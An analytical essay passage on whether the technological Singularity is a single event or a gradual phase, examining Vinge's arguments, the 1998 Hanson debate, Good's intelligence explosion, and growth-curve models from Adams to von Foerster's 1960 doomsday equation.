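# The Singularity as a single moment, and the case for gradual progress

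## What the Singularity means and what is in dispute

The technological Singularity is a hypothetical break in human history caused by intelligence greater than our own. In most accounts this intelligence belongs to machines, though in some it belongs to enhanced humans. Some philosophers and AI researchers defend the idea, while critics regard it as bad forecasting or religion in disguise. *Singularity Hypotheses* (Eden, Moor and colleagues, 2012), a collection with essays from both camps, introduces the Singularity as "an event or phase" that will radically change civilisation before the middle of this century.

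The dispute is mostly about whether the Singularity is an event or a phase. On the single-event view, the decisive change happens in one moment or a very short interval, so it has a date. On the incremental view, transformation is the sum of many advances and their gradual application, and can't be attributed to any single day. Such a phase can last a working lifetime, and people living through it can disagree about whether it has started.

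### The word and its metaphors

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no value or stops behaving smoothly. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, where it would require dividing by zero. The absolute value function, |x|, has a milder one at the same point, where its graph turns a sharp corner. The kind relevant to technology is a finite-time singularity, in which a quantity grows to infinity within a limited time. For example, if t counts years, the quantity 1/(10 − t) starts at 0.1, takes nine years to reach 1, gets to 10 about five weeks before the end of the tenth year, and goes to infinity as t approaches 10. An ordinary exponential curve, which doubles at fixed intervals, never has a singularity.

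Applied to technology, this picture implies that progress becomes infinite on a particular date. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists "infinite progress" among the meanings of the word but adds that few people, if any, find it plausible. He also complains that the name has encouraged critics to assume an infinity and dismiss the idea as unphysical. He thinks they shouldn't, because an equation that goes to infinity in year ten may still fit years one to eight well, and the infinity may be a sign that some other process takes over near that date.

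The other metaphor comes from black holes. According to general relativity, density and the curvature of space-time become infinite or undefined at the centre of a black hole. The event horizon is a boundary around the centre that nothing inside can recross, not even light, so an outside observer never sees what happens within. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, uses the horizon to explain why people today could not foresee life after superintelligence (a mind far beyond the best human one). This claim is about what people can know, and it does not require that anything happen quickly. An astronaut who fell into a large enough black hole would notice nothing special on crossing the horizon, so the metaphor is a poor fit for a dramatic event.

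The earliest known use of "singularity" to describe technological change is in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, a memoir by the mathematician Ulam (1958) about a fellow mathematician who did founding work on game theory and computing. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology and changes in how people live. He wrote that these gave the appearance of approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

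That is one sentence in a long memoir, and it doesn't mention machines that outthink people, although Ulam writes elsewhere in the memoir about von Neumann's work on computers and automata. Superhuman minds became part of the idea later. Ulam doesn't say which of the two men chose the word, or when they talked. "Gives the appearance" is much weaker than a prediction, though Eden has von Neumann forecasting the singularity's arrival. Von Neumann's own essay in Fortune, *Can we survive technology*, describes a crisis of room and organisation, because technological progress had outgrown the planet.

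Eden and colleagues think the word was chosen more with black holes in mind than mathematics. That may be right about later writers, but it fits poorly with Ulam's term, "essential singularity", which comes from complex analysis, the study of functions of complex numbers. Where such a function grows without bound, as 1/x does at zero, mathematicians call the point a pole. Near an essential singularity, the function does not settle towards anything, not even infinity, and comes as close as one likes to every possible value. If Ulam meant the term strictly, which the memoir does not make clear, he was picturing a breakdown of all orderly behaviour, and the soaring curve in later books does not show that.

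### Three meanings, then nine

The word "Singularity" had acquired enough meanings that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, sorted them into three schools in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He gave each school a modest core claim and a strong claim.

The accelerating-change school, whose best-known member is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, holds that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that progress follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so forecasters can predict fairly precisely when artificial intelligence will arrive.

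The intelligence-explosion school, which goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, holds that intelligence produces technology, and that once technology can raise intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. This mechanism is usually called recursive self-improvement. An AI system helps to build a more capable successor, which does the same in turn. In the strong version, each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, like a nuclear chain reaction past its critical point. With an average of 0.9, the chain would end after about ten improvements in total, whereas with 1.1, the fiftieth round alone would produce more than a hundred.

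Yudkowsky calls the remaining school the Event Horizon and associates it with the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. It concerns a prediction horizon, a point beyond which present models of the world no longer give usable forecasts. Its core claim is that minds better than ours will make the future different in kind. Its strong claim is that nobody can know what a superhuman mind would do, so the future after its arrival is absolutely unpredictable. The strong claim rests on an analogy with chess, in which a person would have to play as well as Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to know where it would move.

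Yudkowsky complained that people mix the three together. Although their core claims support one another, their strong claims conflict. For example, someone might describe the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the historical doubling of hardware capacity about every two years, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts the prediction horizon, beyond which no such forecast should be possible. It also contradicts the intelligence explosion, because machines doing the research should have shortened the doubling time.

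The schools also differ on whether the Singularity happens at a particular moment. A smooth exponential has the same shape everywhere, so any date marked on it depends on a threshold that someone chose. The intelligence explosion has a natural threshold, at the point where the average passes one. A prediction horizon is harder to place because it depends on the forecaster and may recede as the forecaster gets closer and learns more.

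Sandberg's own list has nine definitions. Besides Yudkowsky's three and infinite progress, it includes technology that speeds up its own development, the emergence of superintelligence alone, a shift to a new form of organisation, and a crisis caused by growing complexity. The ninth is the inflexion point of an S-shaped curve, where change is fastest and begins to slow. This is a single moment by definition, but nothing has to happen at that moment. Yudkowsky made much the same objection, that the definition has no consequences.

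Sandberg adds that a Singularity could be local (one system or small group pulls ahead) or global (the whole economy changes), and that it could unfold on the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. He writes that people are also confused about whether the important thing is its "point/eventlike character", its uniqueness, or the process as a whole.

For a conference in Munich, the computer scientist Amnon Eden (2010) asked other researchers whether a singularity is a discontinuity like a phase transition, such as water freezing, or a process like one of the futurist Alvin Toffler's "waves", which remake a civilisation over generations. The answers differed. Eden and colleagues found accounts in which the Singularity takes a few hours and others in which it takes years, and by 2016 Eden was allowing for decades. He proposed that every careful account combines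 acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. This is a useful filter, but it doesn't settle his question, because by "discontinuity" he means a turning point in history, which can be slow. In a stricter sense, a discontinuity is a jump in a measured quantity far larger than expected from its earlier trend, and a change spread evenly over thirty years would not qualify. Eden reports that the physicist Eric Chaisson accepts the acceleration and the superintelligence but plays down the discontinuity, because he sees no reason to rank this step above earlier ones on a cosmic scale.

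### Capability and effects

Much of the dispute comes from conflating the claim that machines' capabilities will jump with the claim that their effects on society will jump.

A capability goes through several stages before it has its effects. Invention is getting something to work for the first time. Application is putting it to a particular use, which often means redesigning both the thing and the task. Diffusion is its spread through the people, firms and places that use it. Many technologies bring benefits only after complementary innovations, such as further inventions, new skills and a different way of organising the work. These innovations matter most for a general-purpose technology, one that people use across most of an economy, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions.

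Suppose a program reads X-rays, and its error rate halves every year, from 8 per cent to 4, then 2, then 1. The program improves steadily, but if insurers will cover its unsupervised use only when the error rate is below 1.5 per cent, hospitals change nothing for three years and then all reorganise at once. Suppose instead that the error rate falls a hundredfold overnight, in a country where the law requires a doctor's signature on every scan and half the hospitals keep their images on film. The capability has jumped, but its effects may take twenty years to arrive.

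Sandberg gives a formal version of the X-ray program's steady improvement, which he calls a linear takeover. Human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence grows in a straight line, Y(t) = a + bt. People barely notice differences between machines far below human level, so the machines' apparent intelligence grows like e raised to the power Y. If Y climbs from 0 to 10 in ten equal yearly steps, the machines are halfway up after five years, but their apparent intelligence is less than 1 per cent of its final value. An onlooker would see little change for years and then a sudden jump. Sandberg raises the possibility that the curve also describes machines' power to affect the world. Steady progress could then produce a real break, whereas a jump in impressions alone would disappear with better measurement.

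### The two views

Whether AI's effects will arrive in a single event or accumulate gradually is a separate question from how large they will be. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, divide forecasters into "transformationalists", who expect AI to alter society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt that it can or will. Kurzweil is firmly a transformationalist, yet he describes a smooth exponential produced by a succession of technologies, each of which levels off as the next takes over. Fisher and Severini also argue that the disagreement is fundamentally about the philosophy of history, and that expertise in current AI cannot settle it. That is probably right for long-range forecasts, but it is too pessimistic about capability, since anyone with a decent series of measurements can check whether a jump has already happened.

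The case for a single event is that machines could take over inventing from human brains, which have produced every technology so far and work no faster now than when people first farmed. Progress could then run, as Yudkowsky puts it, on the timescale of transistors instead of neurons. Small advantages in ability may also have large effects. Eden cites Sandberg's remark that a "tiny increment in problem-solving ability and group coordination" separated us from the other apes. A change that took a year would be fast enough to count, compared with the centuries that industrialisation has taken, so the argument doesn't require an infinite value or a literal instant. The slow spread of older inventions isn't much of an objection either, defenders can reply, because a sufficiently capable machine could also design the factory, write the training course and win over the customers. But the case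 still rests on a demanding assumption. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, a philosopher's attack on the idea, Thorstad (2024) points out that the accelerating growth has to be sustained, for most advocates until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that nobody has given good enough reason to expect that.

A defender of the incremental view can grant that AI will change nearly everything but deny that the change has a date, other than one historians might later pick for convenience. On this view, capability comes from many separate advances in hardware, methods and data, most of them unremarkable alone. The effects then depend on application and diffusion, which proceed at different speeds in a hospital, a shipyard and a tax office. Fisher and Severini describe recent work by economists in which one slow sector becomes a bottleneck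 for the industries that depend on its innovations, however fast they could otherwise move. For example, a drug that a machine designs in an afternoon still has to go through a trial. The evidence for the incremental view comes from technologies that could not do their own research or organise their own adoption, so the defender has to show that the delays come from experiments, construction and consent, and would remain if the inventor were a machine.

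## Vernor Vinge's argument for a break in history

Vinge taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University and also wrote science fiction. According to the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and then writing a column of about 900 words on it for the magazine Omni. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, Vinge dates the column to January 1983 and calls it his first attempt at the subject in print. In its best-known passage, he predicts that people will soon create intelligences greater than their own. He predicts that this turn in history will be as hard to see into as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole", and that people will not be able to understand what comes after it.

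Vinge means the centre of the black hole here, whereas Eden's version of the metaphor uses the horizon. The passage is about what people can know, and it doesn't give a date or mechanism or discuss speed. His evidence is the trouble science-fiction writers were having. He wrote that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century ahead had to include a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

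### The argument of 1993

Vinge presented the full argument in March 1993 at a symposium sponsored by NASA and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), he said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He listed four routes. Computers might "wake up" and be superhumanly intelligent. Large networks, together with their users, might do the same. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users could reasonably count as superhuman. Or biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

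Vinge takes the number of routes as a reason for confidence, since only one of them has to work. But he also writes that the first three depend largely on better computer hardware, so they could easily fail together. If each of those three had an even chance, the chance of at least one succeeding would be seven in eight if they were independent, but only one in two if they always succeeded or failed together.

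Vinge also based his date on hardware, extending the steady curve along which computers had improved for decades. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, always placing the event well in the future. Vinge therefore gave calendar years, writing that he would be surprised if the event happened before 2005 or after 2030. The thirty years in his opening sentence ran out in March 2023, but 2030 has not yet passed.

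To predict from a hardware trend when machine minds will arrive, a forecaster has to know how much hardware a mind needs, and experts in 1992 disagreed widely about that. Vinge describes a workshop that year at Thinking Machines Corporation, a supercomputer maker. A minority thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most participants expected computers to match the brain in ten to forty years. Another minority suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believed, so the machines might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, a thousandfold gap closes in about twenty years and a ten-billionfold gap in about sixty-six, or around 2058.

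Vinge also expected the software to be tricky, with many false starts, so he thought machine minds would arrive only after hardware had become much more powerful than the brain. This is sensible, but it weakens his case for a particular range of dates. The date when hardware matches the brain is then at most the earliest that machine minds could arrive, and the hardware trend doesn't set a latest date.

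Vinge next argues that progress will be much more rapid once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. He adds that there "seems no reason" why this progress would not include creating still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter timescale. This is Good's intelligence explosion, and Vinge quotes Good at length. As Vinge states it, the argument depends on there being no obvious objection, but a fairly obvious one is that each improvement might be harder to find than the last.

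Vinge argues mainly by analogy with evolution. Animals can adapt and make inventions, but often no faster than natural selection works, because a new design can be tested only by real animals living or dying with it. Humans can imagine the results of an action before taking it, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He argues that machines running such simulations at much higher speeds would be as far removed from the human past as humans are from the lower animals. He therefore calls the Singularity "a point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

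The analogy works well for problems that someone can solve by thinking. An engineer can test a thousand bridge designs on a computer in an afternoon, because others have already measured how steel bends and breaks. A faster computer does much less to shorten a drug trial, because nobody has yet collected the data needed to simulate one.

The argument has another gap, which comes from Vinge's own distinction between two kinds of superhuman mind. He calls a human-equivalent mind that merely runs fast "weak superhumanity" and a mind of a better kind "strong superhumanity". He doubts that a thousand years of dog thoughts, run at high speed, would produce any human insight. The analogy offers faster simulation, which is mostly the weak kind, but the claim that all our models will fail seems to need the strong kind. To get from weak to strong, Vinge has to rely on the expectation that clever machines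 will design cleverer ones.

He then argues that if the Singularity can happen, it will. He says every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids one only ensures that someone else gets it first. He thinks progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and was terrified of it. He assumes, without discussing it, that rivals can't agree on limits and check that others keep to them. Even if he is right, competition makes the arrival of superhuman machines more likely without making it more sudden. It may make it more gradual, since rivals who take every profitable small step as soon as they can will leave fewer large advances to make.

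### Sudden arrival, slow approach

The single-event view rests mostly on a few sentences in the essay. Vinge writes that the change will throw away all the previous rules, "perhaps in the blink of an eye". He thinks it will probably happen faster than any technical revolution so far, and that the trigger will likely be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers involved. He imagines them protesting that they were "just tweaking some parameters". He wonders what the world will be like a month or two later, or a day or two, and mentions a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours.

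Vinge hedges these sentences with "perhaps", "probably" and "likely". He also qualifies the blink of an eye as being "from the human point of view", a phrase he dropped when he revised the essay for the magazine *Whole Earth Review* as *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). In the next sentence, he predicts that developments once thought to be a million years away will likely happen "in the next century", a much longer period than the blink of an eye suggests.

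Elsewhere in the essay he describes the Singularity approaching gradually, with symptoms that people could watch for. He expected automation to take over higher and higher level jobs. Mathematical software and computer-aided design had already relieved people of most low-level drudgery, he thought, and truly productive work would belong to an ever smaller elite until technological unemployment finally arrived. He also expected ideas to spread faster. When he started writing, his ideas took decades to reach the wider culture. By 1993 the delay seemed closer to eighteen months, although he admits that he may just have been losing his imagination with age. He similarly told Salon (1999) that in the early 1960s it was easy to have ideas 20 or 30 years ahead of events.

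The most gradual approach is what Vinge calls intelligence amplification, in which networks and interfaces make people more capable. He thought this was very likely much easier than building a mind from scratch, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. Work on it was already under way, mostly by people who didn't think of it as intelligence amplification. He thought someone with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any existing written intelligence test. His suggested projects included chess tournaments for teams of humans and computers, portable access to networks, software for group work, and direct links between nerves and silicon. The Internet was advancing fastest, and he thought it "may run us into the Singularity before anything else".

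It is hard to say when amplification would have arrived. A better search tool makes its users slightly more capable, and so does the next one. At some point it may be reasonable to call those users superhuman, but people would disagree about the year, and there might not be any particular event to mark it.

Vinge joins the two halves of his account by comparing the Singularity to the shock in a compressible flow, which moves closer "as we accelerate through the critical speed". When an aircraft flies slower than sound, pressure waves run ahead of it and the air has time to move aside. As it passes the speed of sound, the waves pile up into a thin front, where the pressure jumps. Smooth acceleration can therefore produce an abrupt change, much as the X-ray program's steady improvement could reorganise every hospital at once. This is possible, but Vinge doesn't identify what would correspond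 to the speed of sound.

In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, Vinge (2005) estimated how long the two versions would take. A "soft takeoff" takes years, and people may disagree about exactly when it began and ended. A "hard takeoff" takes perhaps less than 100 hours and has no obvious precursors. He considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and found it very difficult to be optimistic about one. He favoured amplification partly because it might let researchers keep up with events, although he conceded that it might not slow those events down. He listed fire, agriculture and the printing press as earlier changes that one might compare with the Singularity, but thought the rise of humans within the animal kingdom was perhaps the closest.

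The Singularity could take several years, with no clear beginning or end, and still be what Vinge meant.

### A glut of technical riches

In the 1993 essay, Vinge quotes von Neumann's remark about an approaching singularity but adds that von Neumann seems to have been thinking of normal progress. For Vinge, superhuman intelligence is the essence of the singularity. Without it, he writes, "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He cites *The Coming of the Golden Age*, a 1969 book in which the biologist Gunther Stent predicted the end of progress.

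The remark concedes the central observation of the incremental view, that people can invent things faster than a society can put them to use. Vinge evidently thought that superhuman intelligence would remove this limit, but his essay doesn't explain how.

Vinge gives more detail about what we would see if no Singularity came. It might not come because neurons compute far more than most experts thought, or because the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle are right to doubt that machines can think. In that case, he expected hardware performance to start levelling off in the early 2000s, because the designs would have become too complex for people and nobody could automate the work. We would have some very powerful hardware but no way to improve it further, and nothing would ever "wake up". He thought this would probably look like a golden age, though it would also be an end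 of progress.

He returned to this in 1998, when the economist Robin Hanson organised a written debate about his ideas. Hanson invited 34 people to comment, and 13 did (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge replied, and two weeks of open argument followed on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology. In his replies, Vinge proposed "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the maximum effectiveness of a software system grows only with the logarithm of the effectiveness of its hardware. If a thousandfold gain in hardware added three units of effectiveness, a millionfold gain would add only six. He didn't claim that this was true, and he called his own wording a bungle because it gave no way to measure effectiveness.

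Repeated failures of large software projects would be a sign that this future was coming. A sign of the Singularity would be engineers replacing deterministic methods with biological ones in their largest systems, so that within ten or fifteen years the most powerful machines might be best compared to animals. Today's neural networks, which developers train on data rather than write line by line, fit that description fairly well.

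Vinge's alternatives are thus a runaway or a standstill. He leaves out the possibility that ordinary people keep working through the glut with better tools, and that progress continues at about the rate they can manage, because he thinks complexity would defeat them. But people can handle more complexity without anyone becoming cleverer. Damien Sullivan, one of the debaters, pointed to companies, prices, contracts and writing, which let large groups make things that no single member understands, such as a Boeing 747. He concluded that, in terms of superhuman accomplishments, the Singularity had already happened or was under way.

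### The surge as an alternative

Much of the open debate was about speed. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) tried to work out why Vinge expected such rapid progress. Hanson understood him to claim that faster processors, whether brains or chips, lead to faster progress. He objected that progress had accelerated enormously over the previous hundred thousand years while the human brain ran at the same speed, and that computers had become vastly faster over the previous century without much increase in the rate of economic growth.

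The first problem is serious for the analogy with evolution. If people with much the same brains lived for most of that time with stone tools, then much of the gap that impresses Vinge opened after the brain appeared, as people accumulated knowledge and found ways to organise themselves. A critic could therefore read the rise of humankind as evidence for gradual progress.

Hal Finney, a programmer, replied to the second problem that there might be a threshold. He suggested that computers had contributed little because their total power was still tiny compared with that of all human brains, but that within a few decades it could be thousands and then millions of times greater. Hanson accepted this for the sake of argument, but thought it would produce an economy that doubled perhaps every two years, and he wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge. Such an economy would grow 32-fold in a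 decade, which is far faster than ordinary growth but much slower than a change over hours or days.

Finney also raised the possibility that laboratories might produce ideas far faster than society could absorb them, which he thought could cause a "social shear" between people pushing ahead, people hanging back and people trying to hold everything together. Hanson answered that there had always been more ideas than people could implement, and that the rate at which people could absorb change had long been a limiting factor. If so, the glut Vinge described is normal for a growing economy.

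The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford had suggested that some "resistive term" would always slow runaway progress, and that any group that took off would still depend on everyone else for physical necessities. Vinge thought it plausible that such a group would soon have its own infrastructure. In reply to Sandberg's comments on diffusion, he predicted an era of "throw-away" infrastructure, when new technologies would be so superior and so easy to install that even people with huge investments in the old ones would have to switch.

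Under the first answer, human society no longer has to absorb anything, but someone still has to build the new infrastructure, and Vinge doesn't estimate how long that would take. The second would solve the absorption problem if it were true, but he offered it as a belief without evidence, and it is much more believable for software than for ports or power stations. In the same reply he imagined something like a "third-world" distributed through every country, perhaps even city block by city block, which would mean diffusion at very uneven speeds even if the frontier moved quickly.

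Of the commenters, the philosopher Max More made the clearest case for a gradual alternative, writing, "I expect a Surge, not a Singularity." He had no doubt that human-level AI would come eventually, but he thought going from there to something far greater might take years, decades or even centuries. Even a very fast human-level mind would have to run experiments and wait for the results. If superintelligence did appear suddenly, More still expected its effects on the world to be continuous, because it would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of them slower than it was. He compared this with business computing. Firms had used computers for decades before productivity visibly improved, and the gains came as they reorganised their work.

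Alexander Chislenko, another writer on the future of technology, had also stopped believing in a single point at which development would speed up without limit or break unpredictably. He expected periods of accelerating growth in many areas, which would keep outpacing what unaided people could follow.

Vinge replied to More by repeating that he expected a "superfast" transition because people are building devices that can run simulations faster than brains can. This doesn't answer the objection, since More had granted the fast thinking and asked how it would get through the slower parts of the world. Vinge added that a slow transition would be much safer and that he hoped for one.

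Hanson and More both expected an eventful future. In a later article, Hanson wrote that he expected a "societal discontinuity" more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions, both of which remade human life gradually.

### The opaque wall

In his 1993 essay, Vinge returns to the science-fiction writers of the Omni column. He reports that those who tried to extrapolate from real science increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most careful extrapolations led to an unknowable near future. Even interplanetary empires, not just galactic ones, now seemed to belong to posthumans. In his own novels, Vinge avoided this problem by inventing the Zones, regions of the galaxy that differ in how far technology can advance. He told Strange Horizons that they gave him "a very tunable restriction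 on progress".

The future after the singularity may be more predictable than Vinge thought. On the email list, Finney discussed the common comparison of humans facing posthumans to insects facing humans. Butterflies understand nothing about people, he wrote, but they avoid them fairly successfully, and roaches thrive in human houses. A limited mind can make useful predictions about a greater one if it sticks to what it can represent. Vinge replied to similar criticism that his intuition still favoured the strong claim, but that a more level-headed view of superhumans had grown more plausible to him over the previous five or ten years.

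Even if nothing beyond the singularity can be predicted, the change need not happen at one moment. Hanson remarks that today's global economy would stupefy a Roman merchant. The merchant could not have predicted it, yet it developed gradually over two thousand years. A sudden change can also be predictable. A total eclipse arrives within seconds, and astronomers can predict it centuries ahead.

Michael Lorrey, another participant in the debate, argued that the wall also moves, because people's ability to imagine the future grows with their intelligence. For the people involved, the singularity is therefore always ahead. To show that it would happen at a single moment, Vinge needs a further premise, that superhuman minds would change the world very quickly. A limit on what people can imagine doesn't support that premise, so he has to rely on the evolutionary analogy again.

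Vinge's replies in 1998 come close to accepting the separation. He reduced his position to two points, neither of which mentions speed. The first was that superhuman intelligence was plausible if technical progress continued for another few years, and the second was that it would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. He described a near-vertical rise in progress as "just a plausible side effect" of creating superintelligence, and he denied that anything had to become infinite. Hanson had organised the debate on the assumption that Vinge had a specific analysis to examine. He conceded with "O.K. Uncle" and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes will come when we get superhumans.

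In the later posts that Finney and colleagues exchanged, Vinge explained why he still preferred "singularity" to "horizon". A horizon suggests that the same person exists on both sides of it, and he thought the change might be too great for that. He compared it to a four-cell embryo becoming a human child. The comparison suits the size of the change, but an embryo becomes a child by continuous growth over months. Vinge did allow that "horizon" had the advantage of implying ongoing change.

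Vinge still expected a sudden event, even though his two points no longer required one. In September 1998, he said it was foolish to bet but ranked a "very hard takeoff" from a mass of small networked devices as the most likely outcome. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no Singularity at all, because people would never learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with what he called the Metaman scenario, after a book by Gregory Stock, in which humanity and its machines gradually form one large organism. Vinge thought this would probably be a very gentle takeoff, and he recalled a man at a 1982 conference who figured it had happened centuries ago.

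## The growth curves behind a single date

Vinge expected machines to speed up their own development, but he didn't write down an equation for it. Other writers did, and some of their equations come with a date. The simplest version treats technology as something that helps to produce more technology:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is the level of technology on some scale, dA/dt is how fast it rises, and k sets the general pace. The exponent p is the strength of the feedback. Each time A doubles, the speed of progress is multiplied by 2^p, so it doubles if p = 1 and quadruples if p = 2.

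### When growth has a special date

If p is below 1, the growth rate (the yearly rise as a share of A) falls as technology improves. Progress continues, but each doubling takes longer than the one before. If p is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential, so no point on the curve is special. If p is above 1, the growth rate climbs along with A, and A becomes infinite at a definite time,

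t* = A0^(1−p) / (k(p−1)),

where A0 is the starting level.

Suppose A starts at 1 and k is 0.05 a year. Technology then starts off growing at 5 per cent a year whatever the value of p, but the curves separate later:

| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 19 | 2.18 | 2.59 | 20 |
| 20 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |

With p = 2, technology doubles in ten years, grows another tenfold in the next nine, and becomes infinite one year later.

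People often describe the p = 1 curve and then draw a conclusion that needs p = 2. The computer scientist Toby Walsh objects to this in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016), pointing out that many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth, which never becomes infinite. He adds that whether growth looks exponential depends on the scale. Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, like the one used for earthquakes, and nobody has established which scale is right for intelligence.

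The infinity at p = 2 remains on a logarithmic scale, but it looks much less impressive if we plot 1/A instead. Suppose A is the number of tasks a machine can do in an hour. Then 1/A is the number of hours per task, and with p = 2 it falls in a straight line, from one hour at the start to half an hour in year 10, three minutes in year 19 and zero in year 20. Anyone who saw that line would conclude that it has to bend before it reaches zero, because every task takes some time.

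The date is also very sensitive to p. With the same starting values, the curve reaches infinity in year 40 if p = 1.5 and in year 200 if p = 1.1. After twenty years, the p = 1.1 curve has reached 2.87, about 5 per cent above the exponential. I don't think any historical measure of technology is accurate to 5 per cent, so twenty years of data could hardly show whether the curve will reach infinity, let alone when.

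### Good's chain of machines

Good's intelligence explosion argument is the best-known reason to expect feedback this strong. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make.

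Good's argument is convincing for one generation, since a better designer should produce a better machine. Whether an intelligence explosion follows depends on how long each later generation takes and how much it improves on the last, and the argument doesn't establish either.

In a step-by-step version of the p = 2 curve, the first machine takes two years to design a successor that works twice as fast. The successor does the same amount of design work in one year, the next machine in six months, and so on. The total time, 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, never exceeds four years, so infinitely many generations would fit into that period.

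Now suppose each design takes more work than the last, while speed still doubles with each generation. If the work triples every time, the generations take 2, 3, 4.5 and 6.75 years, and the chain slows down. If the work doubles, every generation takes two years and speed grows exponentially, with no final date. If the work grows by half, each generation takes three-quarters as long as the one before, and infinitely many generations fit into eight years.

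Even generations that keep getting shorter may not add up to a finite time. If they take 2 years, then 1, then 2/3, then 1/2, then 2/5, and so on, they become arbitrarily short, but the total passes ten years at the 83rd generation and continues to grow without limit.

The gains can also shrink. In Walsh's example, each improvement is half the size of the last, so a machine that starts at 100 gains 50, 25, 12.5 and so on, and never reaches 200. Even if infinitely many generations could fit into four years, every machine would be less than twice as capable as the first.

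The argument therefore depends on machines getting better at design faster than the next design gets harder, for as many generations as the conclusion requires. Good thought that anyone who could build a machine with an ordinary human intellect could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. This estimate is about how the chain starts, so it is weak evidence about the tenth generation. Economists who measure research productivity have found it falling in many fields.

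Walsh also objects that being good at a task is different from being good at improving one's ability to do it. His example was that neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, but people still had to improve the methods of deep learning. The example is dated, because AI systems now do some AI research, but the distinction still matters because a machine can write excellent code without being able to find a better learning algorithm.

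Good's defenders, however, need only enough generations before growth slows, not infinitely many. Thorstad asks them to justify expecting such sustained growth. In the halving example, five generations take less than four years and produce a machine 32 times as fast as the first. Even if the sixth design then proved impossible, the world would have changed a great deal in a short time.

### Henry Adams and the year 1921

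In *A Law of Acceleration* (Adams, 1904), the American historian Henry Adams tried to find a law of accelerating progress in history. He measured progress by the useful power the world got from coal, which by his rough figures had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships. A passenger in 1905 could hire the use of 30,000 horsepower to cross the ocean, and halving this every ten years back to 1835 gave 234 horsepower, which he considered accurate enough.

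Adams predicted that, at this rate, every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power. But ten doublings multiply power by about a thousand, which is large but not unlimited. He thought the forces available to society had already grown at least that much since 1800, so his law implied another century of similar growth.

Five years later, in an essay on history and physics dated January 1909 and reprinted in *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*, Adams described a law that had an end point. He proposed that human thought passes through phases, much as ice turns to water and then steam, and that each phase lasts the square root of the number of years in the phase before it. He gave the Religious Phase 90,000 years and the Mechanical Phase 300, from 1600 to 1900. The Electric Phase would then last about seventeen and a half years, until 1917, and an Ethereal Phase of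 about four years would bring thought "to the limit of its possibilities in the year 1921". He added that if the Mechanical Phase ran until 2000, the end would come in about 2025.

The rule gives these answers only if one counts in years, and a law of history shouldn't depend on the choice of unit. Three hundred years is 3,600 months, and the square root of 3,600 is 60, so counting in months gives the Electric Phase 60 months, or five years, instead of seventeen.

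The series doesn't converge on a date, either. After the four-year phase, the rule gives phases of about two years, then seventeen months, then fourteen months. Every phase lasts more than a year, so an endless series would take forever. Adams got a final date because he stopped after the Ethereal Phase.

Fisher and Severini treat Adams as an overlooked forerunner of the Singularity, and he does write of "a straight line to infinity". But he was unsure what would happen at the limit. He thought the result might be as surprising as a worm turning into a butterfly, or might be an indefinitely long stationary period in which thought stopped advancing.

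### The population equation

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot produced a much better fit to history. Their article, "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026", appeared in *Science* in November 1960.

They started from a difference between people and other animals. As Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) explains, fruit flies in a jar level off as they crowd one another. People can communicate and cooperate, so the authors supposed that a larger population would be better at keeping itself alive, and would therefore grow at a faster rate. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula, where t is the calendar year:

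N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

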